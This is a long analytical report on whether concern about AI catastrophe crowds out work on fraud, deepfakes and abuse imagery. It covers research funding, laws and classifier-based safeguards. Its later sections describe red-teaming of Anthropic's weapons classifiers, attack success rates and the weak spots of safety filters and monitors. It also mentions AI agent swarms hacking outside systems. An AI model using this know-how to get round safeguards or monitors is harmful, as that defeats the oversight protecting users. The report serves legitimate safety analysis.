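Research on misinformation suffered for political reasons. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse on online platforms, lost much of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation by Republicans who accused it of helping the government censor people. In December 2023 its researchers had reported suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, a collection of images used to train image generators. Stanford denied closing the Observatory and said its child safety work would continue. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major US government funder of research, said it would no longer support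 work on combating misinformation if that work could infringe on Americans' free speech, and it cancelled existing grants.

These were real reductions in work on present harms. The Foundation cited free speech as its reason, and the congressional investigators cited censorship. Neither cited weapons. Staffing and grant records contain no evidence on whether officials would have defended this research more vigorously if they had been less focused on catastrophe.

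None of the critics or researchers discussed so far names a team, a grant or a post that moved from fraud, harassment or abuse imagery to weapons. Strauss and colleagues come closest, writing that OpenAI's early research on released systems gave way to work on existential risks and profitable applications. Their example is OpenAI's decision to let its image generator depict brands and real people. That decision could affect deepfakes, but it made a product more attractive to users and didn't move anyone to weapons work.

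## Whether public concern and lawmaking moved away from present harms

Calo's warning that attention is finite applied mainly to the public and its representatives. If alarm about catastrophe drew their attention away from fraud and deepfakes, people who read about extinction would worry less about ordinary harms, and governments would have done less to study and ban them.

### What extinction headlines did to readers

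Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on readers directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The paper reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

They divided the participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about harms AI already does to society, the third read about its benefits, and the fourth read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

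Participants then rated existential dangers, immediate harms and benefits. In February, 3,000 people rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked another 3,000 people about likelihood and impact separately. In June they asked 4,800 new people all three questions and had them rate every statement in each category instead of one picked at random.

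If extinction talk distracts readers, the extinction headlines should lower their ratings of immediate harms. That happened in one of seven comparisons:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
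| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a result seriously when its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and some would have fallen below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the P-values upwards.

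The May result on impact is the only one that favours the critics. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared in June, when more people took part and each gave more ratings. That is weak evidence of distraction, though a critic could fairly ask for another replication. The headlines did affect participants. Those who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale, but they still thought immediate harms were more likely.

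The ratings don't measure whether coverage of extinction displaces coverage of deepfakes. Someone can rate both nine out of ten because the scales are separate, but a newspaper has limited space. If an editor who runs ten stories on AI a month replaces three about deepfakes with three about extinction, readers may care about deepfakes as much as before, but a school that would have learned from those stories how to help a victim will not. The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, which may differ from the effect of years of coverage.

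The experiments also did not test warnings about weapons separately from other warnings about existential danger. A headline about a chatbot that helps someone grow a virus might affect people differently. The experiments combined immediate harms, including bias, misinformation and job losses, into one category, so there is no separate rating for fraud or abuse imagery.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open whether institutions have shifted their agendas, money, expertise or regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues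 that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

### Searches, grants and front pages

Some evidence on public attention comes from Google searches around the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared about two months apart. During and after that spring, people generally searched for prominent critics, such as Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, and for groups such as the AI Now Institute about as often as before, or more often. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose.

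A statistical model fitted to those searches at the end of 2023 estimated how interest in extinction affected interest in other subjects. More interest in extinction was associated with less interest in copyright (by about 0.3 standard deviations) and, by a similar amount, more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model accounted for general interest in AI but assumed that nothing else influenced both kinds of search. The model's creator worked in AI governance, leaned towards the safety side, and called the evidence weak.

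The Ford Foundation increased its funding for two of the critics' organisations in the same period. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its grants to DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Both organisations work mainly on bias and labour, so these grants are weak evidence about funding for work on scams or abuse imagery.

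Some evidence from the same year supports the critics. At the British government's international AI summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. A few days earlier, President Biden had signed the executive order that Khlaaf and colleagues later criticized for its computing threshold, but the order also addressed fraud, deception, bias, privacy and lost jobs.

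All of this evidence predates most weapons safeguards, and none of it separates the effect of extinction talk from the effect of ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats that separation as the main test of the distraction argument, which must show that extinction talk caused any rise in hype and investment and that the rise pulled effort away from current harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT drew people to generative AI, and concern about its dangers followed. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when a speaker talks only about systems that do not exist and plays down current harms.

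By October 2026 some people who reject forecasts of extinction had a newer complaint, that the media favour extinction over better-grounded dangers. They pointed out that when swarms of AI agents hacked outside systems that summer, the attacks made few headlines, while Coxon's resignation and his warning that AI might kill everyone made far more. The attacks got less coverage because news of hacking is routine and they did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas a story about everyone dying is vivid.

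That example compares two kinds of feared catastrophe, since the worry about agent swarms is that they might one day disable much of the internet, so it is weak evidence about attention to scams or intimate imagery. Routine news coverage also looks different from coverage of one exceptional episode. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared press coverage with a collection of academic papers on AI risk. Malicious use ranked second in the news and third in the papers. Misinformation ranked seventh in the papers and played a larger role in the news. On this evidence, journalists paid somewhat more attention than academics to harm with visible victims, at least before the burst of coverage in 2026.

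Experts' concerns are also spread across several areas of risk rather than concentrated on weapons. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The largest share, 26.8%, chose weapons and cyberattacks, which the study treats as a single area, while 23.5% chose the centralisation of power and 22.1% chose disinformation.

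### What governments asked their AI institutes to study

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change complicates both sides' arguments. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The government's examples of those risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

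It also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team's work included finding ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. Earlier that month, ministers had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making such images.

In this case, weapons, fraud and abuse imagery all gained official attention, while bias lost it. People who care mainly about discrimination have grounds for complaint, but the institute's weapons work did not displace work on the kinds of misuse this report covers. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination. He also said the change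 matched what the public expected of such an institute.

The institute's new remit does not show how many people work on each subject. When Kyle announced the change, he said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If both were right, the new name mostly described what the staff already did, apart from the criminal misuse team. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, and describes its mission broadly as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

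Khlaaf, a critic of the focus on CBRN weapons, raised a different objection in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, which concentrated on the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. She welcomed signs that the institute might examine how armed forces use AI, but feared that superficial checks in the name of security would lead to approval of such systems before they were ready. She did not complain that fraud or image abuse had lost priority.

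The change to the American institute fits the critics' account better. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the centre's security evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and does not list fraud, harassment or abuse imagery. Critics had used a word close to "demonstrable" for the harms they wanted governments to address instead.

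Lutnick's stated grievance, however, was that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He gave no sign of having weighed fraud against biology. The centre is part of NIST, the government's standards agency, and relies on expertise elsewhere in government for its security testing. It leads a taskforce on national security testing that included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Other bodies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, handle consumer fraud, so its absence from the centre's list does not prove that the federal government ignored it.

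### Laws on catastrophe and laws on abuse

Legislators have passed both kinds of law, often in the same places:

| Place | Catastrophic risk | Present-day misuse |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Laws of 2024 against sexual deepfakes and AI-made CSAM |
| New York | The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, places similar duties on large developers | A 2023 law against sharing sexual deepfakes without consent |
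| United States, federal | No statute when Congress passed the Take It Down Act | The Take It Down Act (2025) against non-consensual intimate imagery |
| European Union | A code of practice (2025) for the most capable general-purpose models | A ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent, or CSAM, from 2 December 2026 |

In both states the laws on sexual images came first. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against sexual deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which representatives had criticized for its focus on extreme misuse. He signed SB 53 a year later. If work on catastrophe had kept California's legislators from dealing with deepfakes, the deepfake laws should have come after SB 53.

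The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. President Trump signed it in May 2025, two weeks before the Commerce Department gave its AI centre a list of risks that did not include such images. A government can therefore direct its technical testers towards weapons while its legislators and prosecutors deal with abuse.

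The two kinds of law also place duties on different people. SB 53 applies to a few rich companies, while the deepfake laws apply mainly to people who make or share the images and to the websites that host them. A developer's lawyers could therefore work on complying with SB 53 without taking any time from the police officers who investigate deepfakes.

Fraud is largely missing from both columns, partly because existing laws forbid it whatever tool the fraudster uses. The laws on present-day misuse therefore cannot show whether legislators would have required AI companies to do more about scams if they had worried less about weapons.

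In 2024 a House of Lords committee said that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee's list of near-term risks included child sexual exploitation material, cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. It thought catastrophic risks were less likely but impossible to rule out.

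### The European ban

The EU's ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes is the strictest of these measures on abuse. The European Commission did not mention such tools when it proposed changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, added a ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament inserted a similar one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Politico, as relayed in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, traces the ban to the outrage after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, briefly let users make sexualised images of real people, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini.

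The ban covers purpose-built tools such as "nudification" apps. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), it can also apply to a provider whose system was built for something else if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. Companies that sell general image generators therefore have a legal reason to build safeguards against such images, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

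The EU ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on schedule, on 2 December 2026. The same day, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said that removing images after the harm was done was "not nearly enough". That is a fair criticism of laws such as the Take It Down Act, which rely on victims to report images already online.

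According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law that introduced the ban also postponed until August 2028 the duties for high-risk AI in products that existing EU rules cover. It gave older systems that generate synthetic images, sound and text until December 2026 to meet transparency requirements. The EU therefore added one present-day protection while delaying others, and weapons had no obvious part in that decision.

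### How the EU code ranks risks

Weapons and present harms compete most directly in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The code's safety chapter applies to models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, meaning danger large enough to affect society as a whole.

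Developers must always assess the code's four named dangers, from CBRN threats to harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that they are expected to identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes an appendix in which one part lists broad types of risk, such as major accidents and damage to democratic processes, that a company uses to compile its own list, and another part names the four that need particular attention. This arrangement is more balanced than the four categories alone suggest, and its legal weight helps explain why OpenAI restored manipulation to its own framework.

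An earlier draft of the code, the third, from March 2025, was much more lopsided. The drafters had separated a main list of risks from a secondary one from the start, but this draft changed the secondary list from "additional" to "optional", as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes. The optional list included bias, discrimination and privacy, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which campaigns for digital rights.

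*Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025), a joint letter from a group of organisations to Virkkunen, objected that the draft AI code had downgraded CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery to voluntary measures in an appendix. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow what legislators had already agreed in the Act.

The third draft would probably affect how a company divides its testing time. If a developer had 100 working days for testing before a release, and each of the four mandatory risks took 25, it could test for abuse imagery only by adding days that the code did not require. Removing CBRN from the mandatory list would free 25 days. The company would not have to spend them on abuse imagery, but under the third draft, testing for either subject would draw on the same limited staff time.

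The drafters' reasons for the change give less support to the displacement argument. CDT attributed the change to a narrow reading of the AI Act. Tech Policy Press reports that a participant in a workshop on the code spoke of reducing the demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. On that account, industrial competition prompted the cut, and the priority given to weapons only determined which risks stayed on the list.

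The final code, published in July 2025, restored some of what the critics wanted. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, said that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that model providers had won important concessions, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, welcomed the changes but stressed that the code remained voluntary.

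*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits the safety chapter to providers of the most capable models and excludes AI systems, the finished products built on models. Like the computing threshold in Biden's order, the code would therefore miss many of the tools people use to make abuse imagery, whatever risks it put first. The 2026 ban covers small nudification apps directly, so it probably mattered more to their victims than losing a place in the code in 2025.

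### Where the two sets of rules share resources

Most of the rules on both catastrophe and abuse date from 2025 and 2026. If lawmakers had a fixed amount of attention, we would expect fewer rules on abuse in the years when they were busy with catastrophe. Displacement is still possible, but to show it, critics need an example of an abuse bill or agency programme that failed because officials were busy with weapons. The third draft of the EU code comes closest, and its drafters partly reversed the change it made within four months.

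Work on weapons and work on present harms are more likely to compete in enforcement than in lawmaking. The EU's AI Office receives safety frameworks, model reports and notices of serious incidents from developers that sign the code, and it also helps enforce the ban on sexual deepfake tools. An official who spends a week on a company's biological tests has one less week for the makers of deepfake apps. Figures on how the Office divides its staff would be far better evidence than a count of laws on each subject.

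Enforcement of the ban began slowly. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible on its first day, according to a figure from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation reported by UA.News. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act, and appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. Work on weapons cannot explain the missing authorities, because the AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises the most capable models.

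## Whether the same classifiers and refusal methods stop both kinds of misuse

The claim that weapons safeguards also protect victims of fraud and abuse depends partly on how much of a safeguard against pathogen requests developers can reuse against scams, and on whether any developer has done so.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and at that stage it has no tendency to refuse requests. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes the next stage, fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Some of these are finished conversations for the model to imitate, which can include polite refusals. The model also writes its own answers. A person or another AI system gives each one a score, called a reward,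 and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The result is a policy, meaning a tendency to answer some requests and decline others. How cautious it is depends on the rewards. If a developer gives 1 point for helping an honest user, takes away 99 for helping a malicious one, and gives nothing for a refusal, the model earns more on average by refusing whenever the chance of malice is above 1%. If the penalty is only 4 points, it should refuse above 20%. The developer can therefore use the same training procedure for pathogens and scams, with a different penalty for each.

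The procedure can use only the information in the request. If 200 people ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice and one of them is a scammer, the chance that any one request is malicious is 0.5%. Even under the harsher penalty, a model trained as designed should therefore help all 200, including the scammer.

In newer models, the method is even less specific to one kind of harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's main reasoning models learn the text of its safety policies and reason about what those policies permit, an approach it calls deliberative alignment. The same process can be used for policies on romance scams and on nerve agents.

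Results still differ a good deal between harms. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives scores for an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on a deliberately difficult set of long conversations. The scores show how often the model avoided giving an unsafe answer:

| Kind of request | Answers that were not unsafe |
|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7% |
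| Intent to self-harm | 95.0% |
| Threatening harassment | 83.2% |
| Violent illicit activity | 81.7% |
| Nonviolent illicit activity | 69.2% |

The model OpenAI tested scored lowest on nonviolent illicit activity, the closest of the test's eleven categories to fraud. The test has no separate category for CBRN weapons. The same model scored 100% on nonviolent illicit requests in an older, easier test, so the weakness appeared only in more realistic conversations.

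The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak times don't show whether protections are weaker in some categories because companies tried less or because innocent requests make harmful ones harder to block. The model did best on sexual material about children, which fits the second explanation because such material has almost no innocent use. But companies also have strong legal reasons to work hard on child safety, and the test conversations may be harder in some categories than in others.

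### How Anthropic built its weapons classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe building them in five steps:

1. They wrote a set of rules in ordinary English, which they call a constitution. It lists restricted subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry.
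2. They had a model without refusal training write requests covering every rule, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. They multiplied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding known and newly generated jailbreak attempts.
4. They trained two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each piece of a word estimates whether the whole answer will turn out harmful.
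5. They set a threshold. If the score rises above it, the system blocks the exchange, even halfway through a sentence.

A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about CBRN weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

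For the next version, Sharma and colleagues wrote rules about chemical weapons only, added many more harmless examples and reset the thresholds. In tests with software-generated attacks, 86% succeeded against a model that relied on refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded when classifiers were added, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers increased the computing needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

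The researchers tested a sample of the attacks that people had made on the prototype. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% after refusal training and 0.5% with both classifiers added. The first two rates are low partly because many attackers had softened their questions until they were hardly harmful. Even so, the classifiers reduced the success rate far more than refusal training did. A company that used refusal training against scams but no dedicated classifier would be relying on the weaker of the two protections.

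### The 2026 successor

The first classifiers judged the question and the answer separately, so they could miss an answer that was harmful only given the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate filters with one that reads the whole exchange. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but the new filter needed 50% more compute than the earlier pair.

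They reduced the computation needed by checking in two stages. The first stage uses a probe, a simple formula that turns the internal numbers a language model produces as it writes into a score for harmfulness. The probe adds little computation because the model has already produced those numbers. In an illustrative calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 377,000 arithmetic operations per piece of text for a probe and about 8 billion for a small separate classifier, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe checks every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to the classifier that needs more computation. The final decision combines both scores.

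| | 2025 version, chemical weapons | 2026 version, CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on ordinary users | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Test against attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests | One serious weakness in about 198,000 human attempts |

The attack results in the table come from different kinds of tests, so they do not show how much stronger the successor is. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system, but Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design flagged only 0.073% of traffic. Much of the improvement for ordinary users probably came from better training and calibration, and the new design mainly reduced the compute the system needs and made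 it harder to beat.

Costs this low weaken one argument for displacement. When classifiers added almost a quarter to the cost of every answer, a company might have hesitated to add another set for fraud. A second probe would cost almost nothing to run, but it could send more traffic to the second stage, which is the expensive part. That stage received about 5.5% of traffic in the trial. If a scam probe sent on 30% because so many ordinary letters resemble scams, the second stage would have more than five times as much to process.

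### Topic and context

A request for help with a weapon is usually easy to recognize by its subject. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first tier of OpenAI's biology safeguard only determines whether the content is about biology, and a more careful check follows. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, so a filter can rule out nearly all requests by topic alone. Mistakes mainly affect a small group of students and scientists. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in chemistry, where refusals of harmless questions rose more noticeably than they did overall.

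Scams have no distinctive topic, since both fraudulent and honest messages may be about a parcel, a pension, a job or a romance. A bank and a fraudster can even send identically worded warnings about an account. Rescorla describes the content that developers want to block as "qualitatively similar to legitimate use cases".

This causes a problem at the second step of Anthropic's procedure. A developer could write a rule against deceptive letters and generate 10,000 of them, along with 10,000 honest business letters, but if the two sets contain nearly the same sentences, no amount of training will teach a classifier to separate them. The developer would also need to list what to permit, which Sharma and colleagues consider essential for avoiding needless refusals. For scams, that list would include most business correspondence.

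Whether a message is harassment depends on who sends it and who receives it. "I saw you at the station this morning" is friendly from a colleague and frightening from a former partner whom the recipient has blocked. A classifier that reads only the message cannot tell which it is unless the user explains. Some harassers do explain, and some scammers state their purpose, and filters can catch those requests about as easily as requests about weapons.

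A classifier cannot tell from a sexual image alone whether the person shown consented, which is what determines whether it is non-consensual intimate imagery. A developer can avoid the question by blocking every sexual image of an identifiable person, but this also means refusing people who want pictures of themselves. CSAM is closer to weapons misuse because the content itself is the offence and no one's consent could make it acceptable. But text classifiers cannot examine images, so developers need other models to detect CSAM, and laws against possessing it restrict the examples they can use to train those models.

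Reading the question together with the answer helped Anthropic's weapons classifiers, and it would probably help with harassment too. Account records could help more. If one account wrote invoice reminders to 500 strangers on behalf of six different banks, a classifier that examines one exchange at a time would pass every reminder, because each looks innocent by itself. The published weapons work advanced most in judging single exchanges, while scam investigators depend more on patterns across many exchanges.

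Weapons safeguards also benefit from the number of steps a weapon takes to make. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful participant. If the process takes ten steps and the attacker needs all ten answers, the chance of success is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A filter that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore still stop most attempts. A scammer who needs only one letter has a 60% chance of getting it past the same filter, and can try again if the first request fails.

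### Rare requests and false alarms

Scams are much more common than attempts to build weapons, so a scam filter's flags are more likely to be right than those of a weapons filter with the same error rate. Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless messages and each filter wrongly flags 4,000 of them. That 0.4% rate is close to the increase in refusals that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers caused. If there are also 10 weapons requests and the weapons filter catches them all, 10 of its 4,010 flags are right, or 0.25%. If there are 1,000 scam requests and the scam filter catches them all, 1,000 of its 5,000 flags are right, or 20%.

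The calculation so far assumes that scams are as easy to recognise as weapons requests. The last column of the table below assumes they are harder, so the scam filter wrongly flags ten times as many honest messages and misses 400 of the scams.

| Per million harmless messages | Weapons filter | Scam filter, equally accurate | Scam filter, less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
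| Harmful requests caught | 10 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.25% | 20% | 1.5% |
| Harmless messages flagged for each request caught | 400 | 4 | 67 |

A flag from even the less accurate scam filter is six times as likely to be correct as one from the weapons filter. That makes the scam filter more useful to an investigator who reads the flags, but it is far worse for customers because it interrupts 40,000 harmless conversations, compared with 4,000 for the weapons filter. Which matters more depends on what the company does with a flag, because it can accept many more mistakes from a filter that quietly refers accounts for review than from one that blocks answers.

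A company also has to decide how many harmless messages it is willing to block for each harmful one it stops. Blocking 400 harmless messages to catch one person seeking help with a pathogen may be reasonable when thousands of lives could be at stake. It is harder to justify blocking 67 to stop one scam letter, particularly if the scammer can write the letter without AI.

A second check improves the weapons filter more than the scam filter. Suppose a more careful classifier clears 99% of the weapons filter's false alarms because it can distinguish a chemistry student's question from a request for production instructions. That leaves 40 false alarms and 10 real requests, so 20% of the flags are correct. The same check might clear only half of the scam filter's 40,000 false alarms, since honest and dishonest letters read alike even on careful reading. That would leave 20,000 false alarms and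 600 real requests, so about 3% of the flags would be correct. In this example, the scam filter loses its advantage once both systems have two stages.

### Filters that cover many harms

Some developers built filters for ordinary misuse from the start. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a language model that checks both requests and answers for several kinds of harm. It also reports that adapting the model to a different set of rules with some further training took less data and worked better than training a new filter from scratch. This is direct evidence that an existing filter can help in building another, but the tests used collections of toxic and otherwise objectionable messages and did not adapt a weapons filter to fraud.

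OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* distinguishes filters with built-in definitions of harm from filters that apply whatever rules they receive. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, are the second kind. A website gives the model a written policy and a message, and the model judges whether the message breaks the policy and outputs its reasoning. The website can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas with an older classifier it would have to label thousands of examples and retrain the model. OpenAI's suggested uses include detecting reviews that appear to be fake, a problem close to fraud.

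OpenAI tested how well such a filter handles several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model gave the right answer on every policy for 46.3% of messages, and the company's internal version did so for 52.2%. This measure is strict, since a filter that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get all five right only about 47% of the time. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and suggests that developers consider one for more complex risks. A flexible filter therefore offers basic protection against other harms with little extra effort, but the best results still require dedicated work on each.

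A wider comparison comes from Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*. They collected more than 150 published safety policies from eight fields, such as social media, finance and cybersecurity, turned them into more than 100,000 safe and unsafe examples, and tested 19 filters. Their main score, F1, is high only if a filter catches most unsafe messages and raises few false alarms. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

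| Filter | Private messages on social media | Finance, including fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 49.7 | 64.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, larger version (Meta) | 61.2 | 49.6 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 62.1 | 58.5 | 83.5 |
| Granite Guardian, smaller version (IBM) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 85.0 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 20.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Most of these filters did best on cybersecurity, which, like biology, has its own vocabulary. But Granite Guardian's score on finance shows that a filter can do well on fraud, at least when the examples come from written rules. Results varied widely across kinds of risk. Kang and colleagues found that filters did better on whole conversations than on single requests, and that they withstood attacks better when the harm was severe. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that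 general-purpose filters depend heavily on how explicit a request's purpose is, and that they miss a larger share of the requests a model would answer than of those it would refuse.

The Llama Guard results suggest that a filter's capacity is limited, so covering one harm can weaken it on another. Kang and colleagues report that later versions in a series covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on common ones. Between the second and fourth versions, Llama Guard's score rose on private messages and fell on finance and cybersecurity. Adding weapons to a company's general filter could therefore make it slightly worse on scams, even if no staff are reassigned. Separate filters for each harm avoid this but require more work.

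None of the eight fields in the comparison covers biological or chemical weapons, so it does not show how well a single filter would work on both weapons and fraud. Kang and colleagues also balanced safe and unsafe examples, while on a real service harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones. A filter that looks precise in the test could still produce the thousands of false alarms in the earlier example.

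### What a fraud team could reuse

A company that already has weapons classifiers would not have to begin again to build one for scams, but it could not simply change the label either:

| Part of the weapons system | What a fraud or harassment team would need to do |
|---|---|
| Software that generates examples and trains classifiers | Reuse it |
| Translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak attempts | Reuse most of them |
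| Probes and two-stage checking | Reuse the design, with new training |
| Written rules | Write new ones, probably with exceptions for a great deal of honest correspondence |
| Threshold | Set it again, weighing more false alarms against smaller individual harms |
| Paid attackers and scoring of their results | Keep the payments, but find a new measure of success |
| Records across accounts | Rely on them much more |

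Scoring is a less obvious obstacle. To judge an attack on the weapons classifiers, Anthropic's software compared the answer with a list of technical details that an unprotected model would have supplied. This method relies on useful answers about weapons containing particular facts. A convincing romance scam letter contains no facts that an honest letter lacks, so a tester would have to judge how likely it is to deceive someone.

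Even among weapons, the rate of wrongful refusals depended on the rules. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN rules, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, while rules limited to chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap shows that a method can work under new rules without keeping its low rate of false alarms.

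### Where developers used the methods

Sharma and colleagues presented their rules as a way to adapt quickly to new threats, but both Anthropic studies used only rules and test questions about weapons. The studies show that the method could probably serve other purposes, but they give no example of Anthropic using it against scams or harassment. Anthropic has since built classifiers for cybersecurity, which suggests that the approach extends to at least one other field with a recognisable vocabulary.

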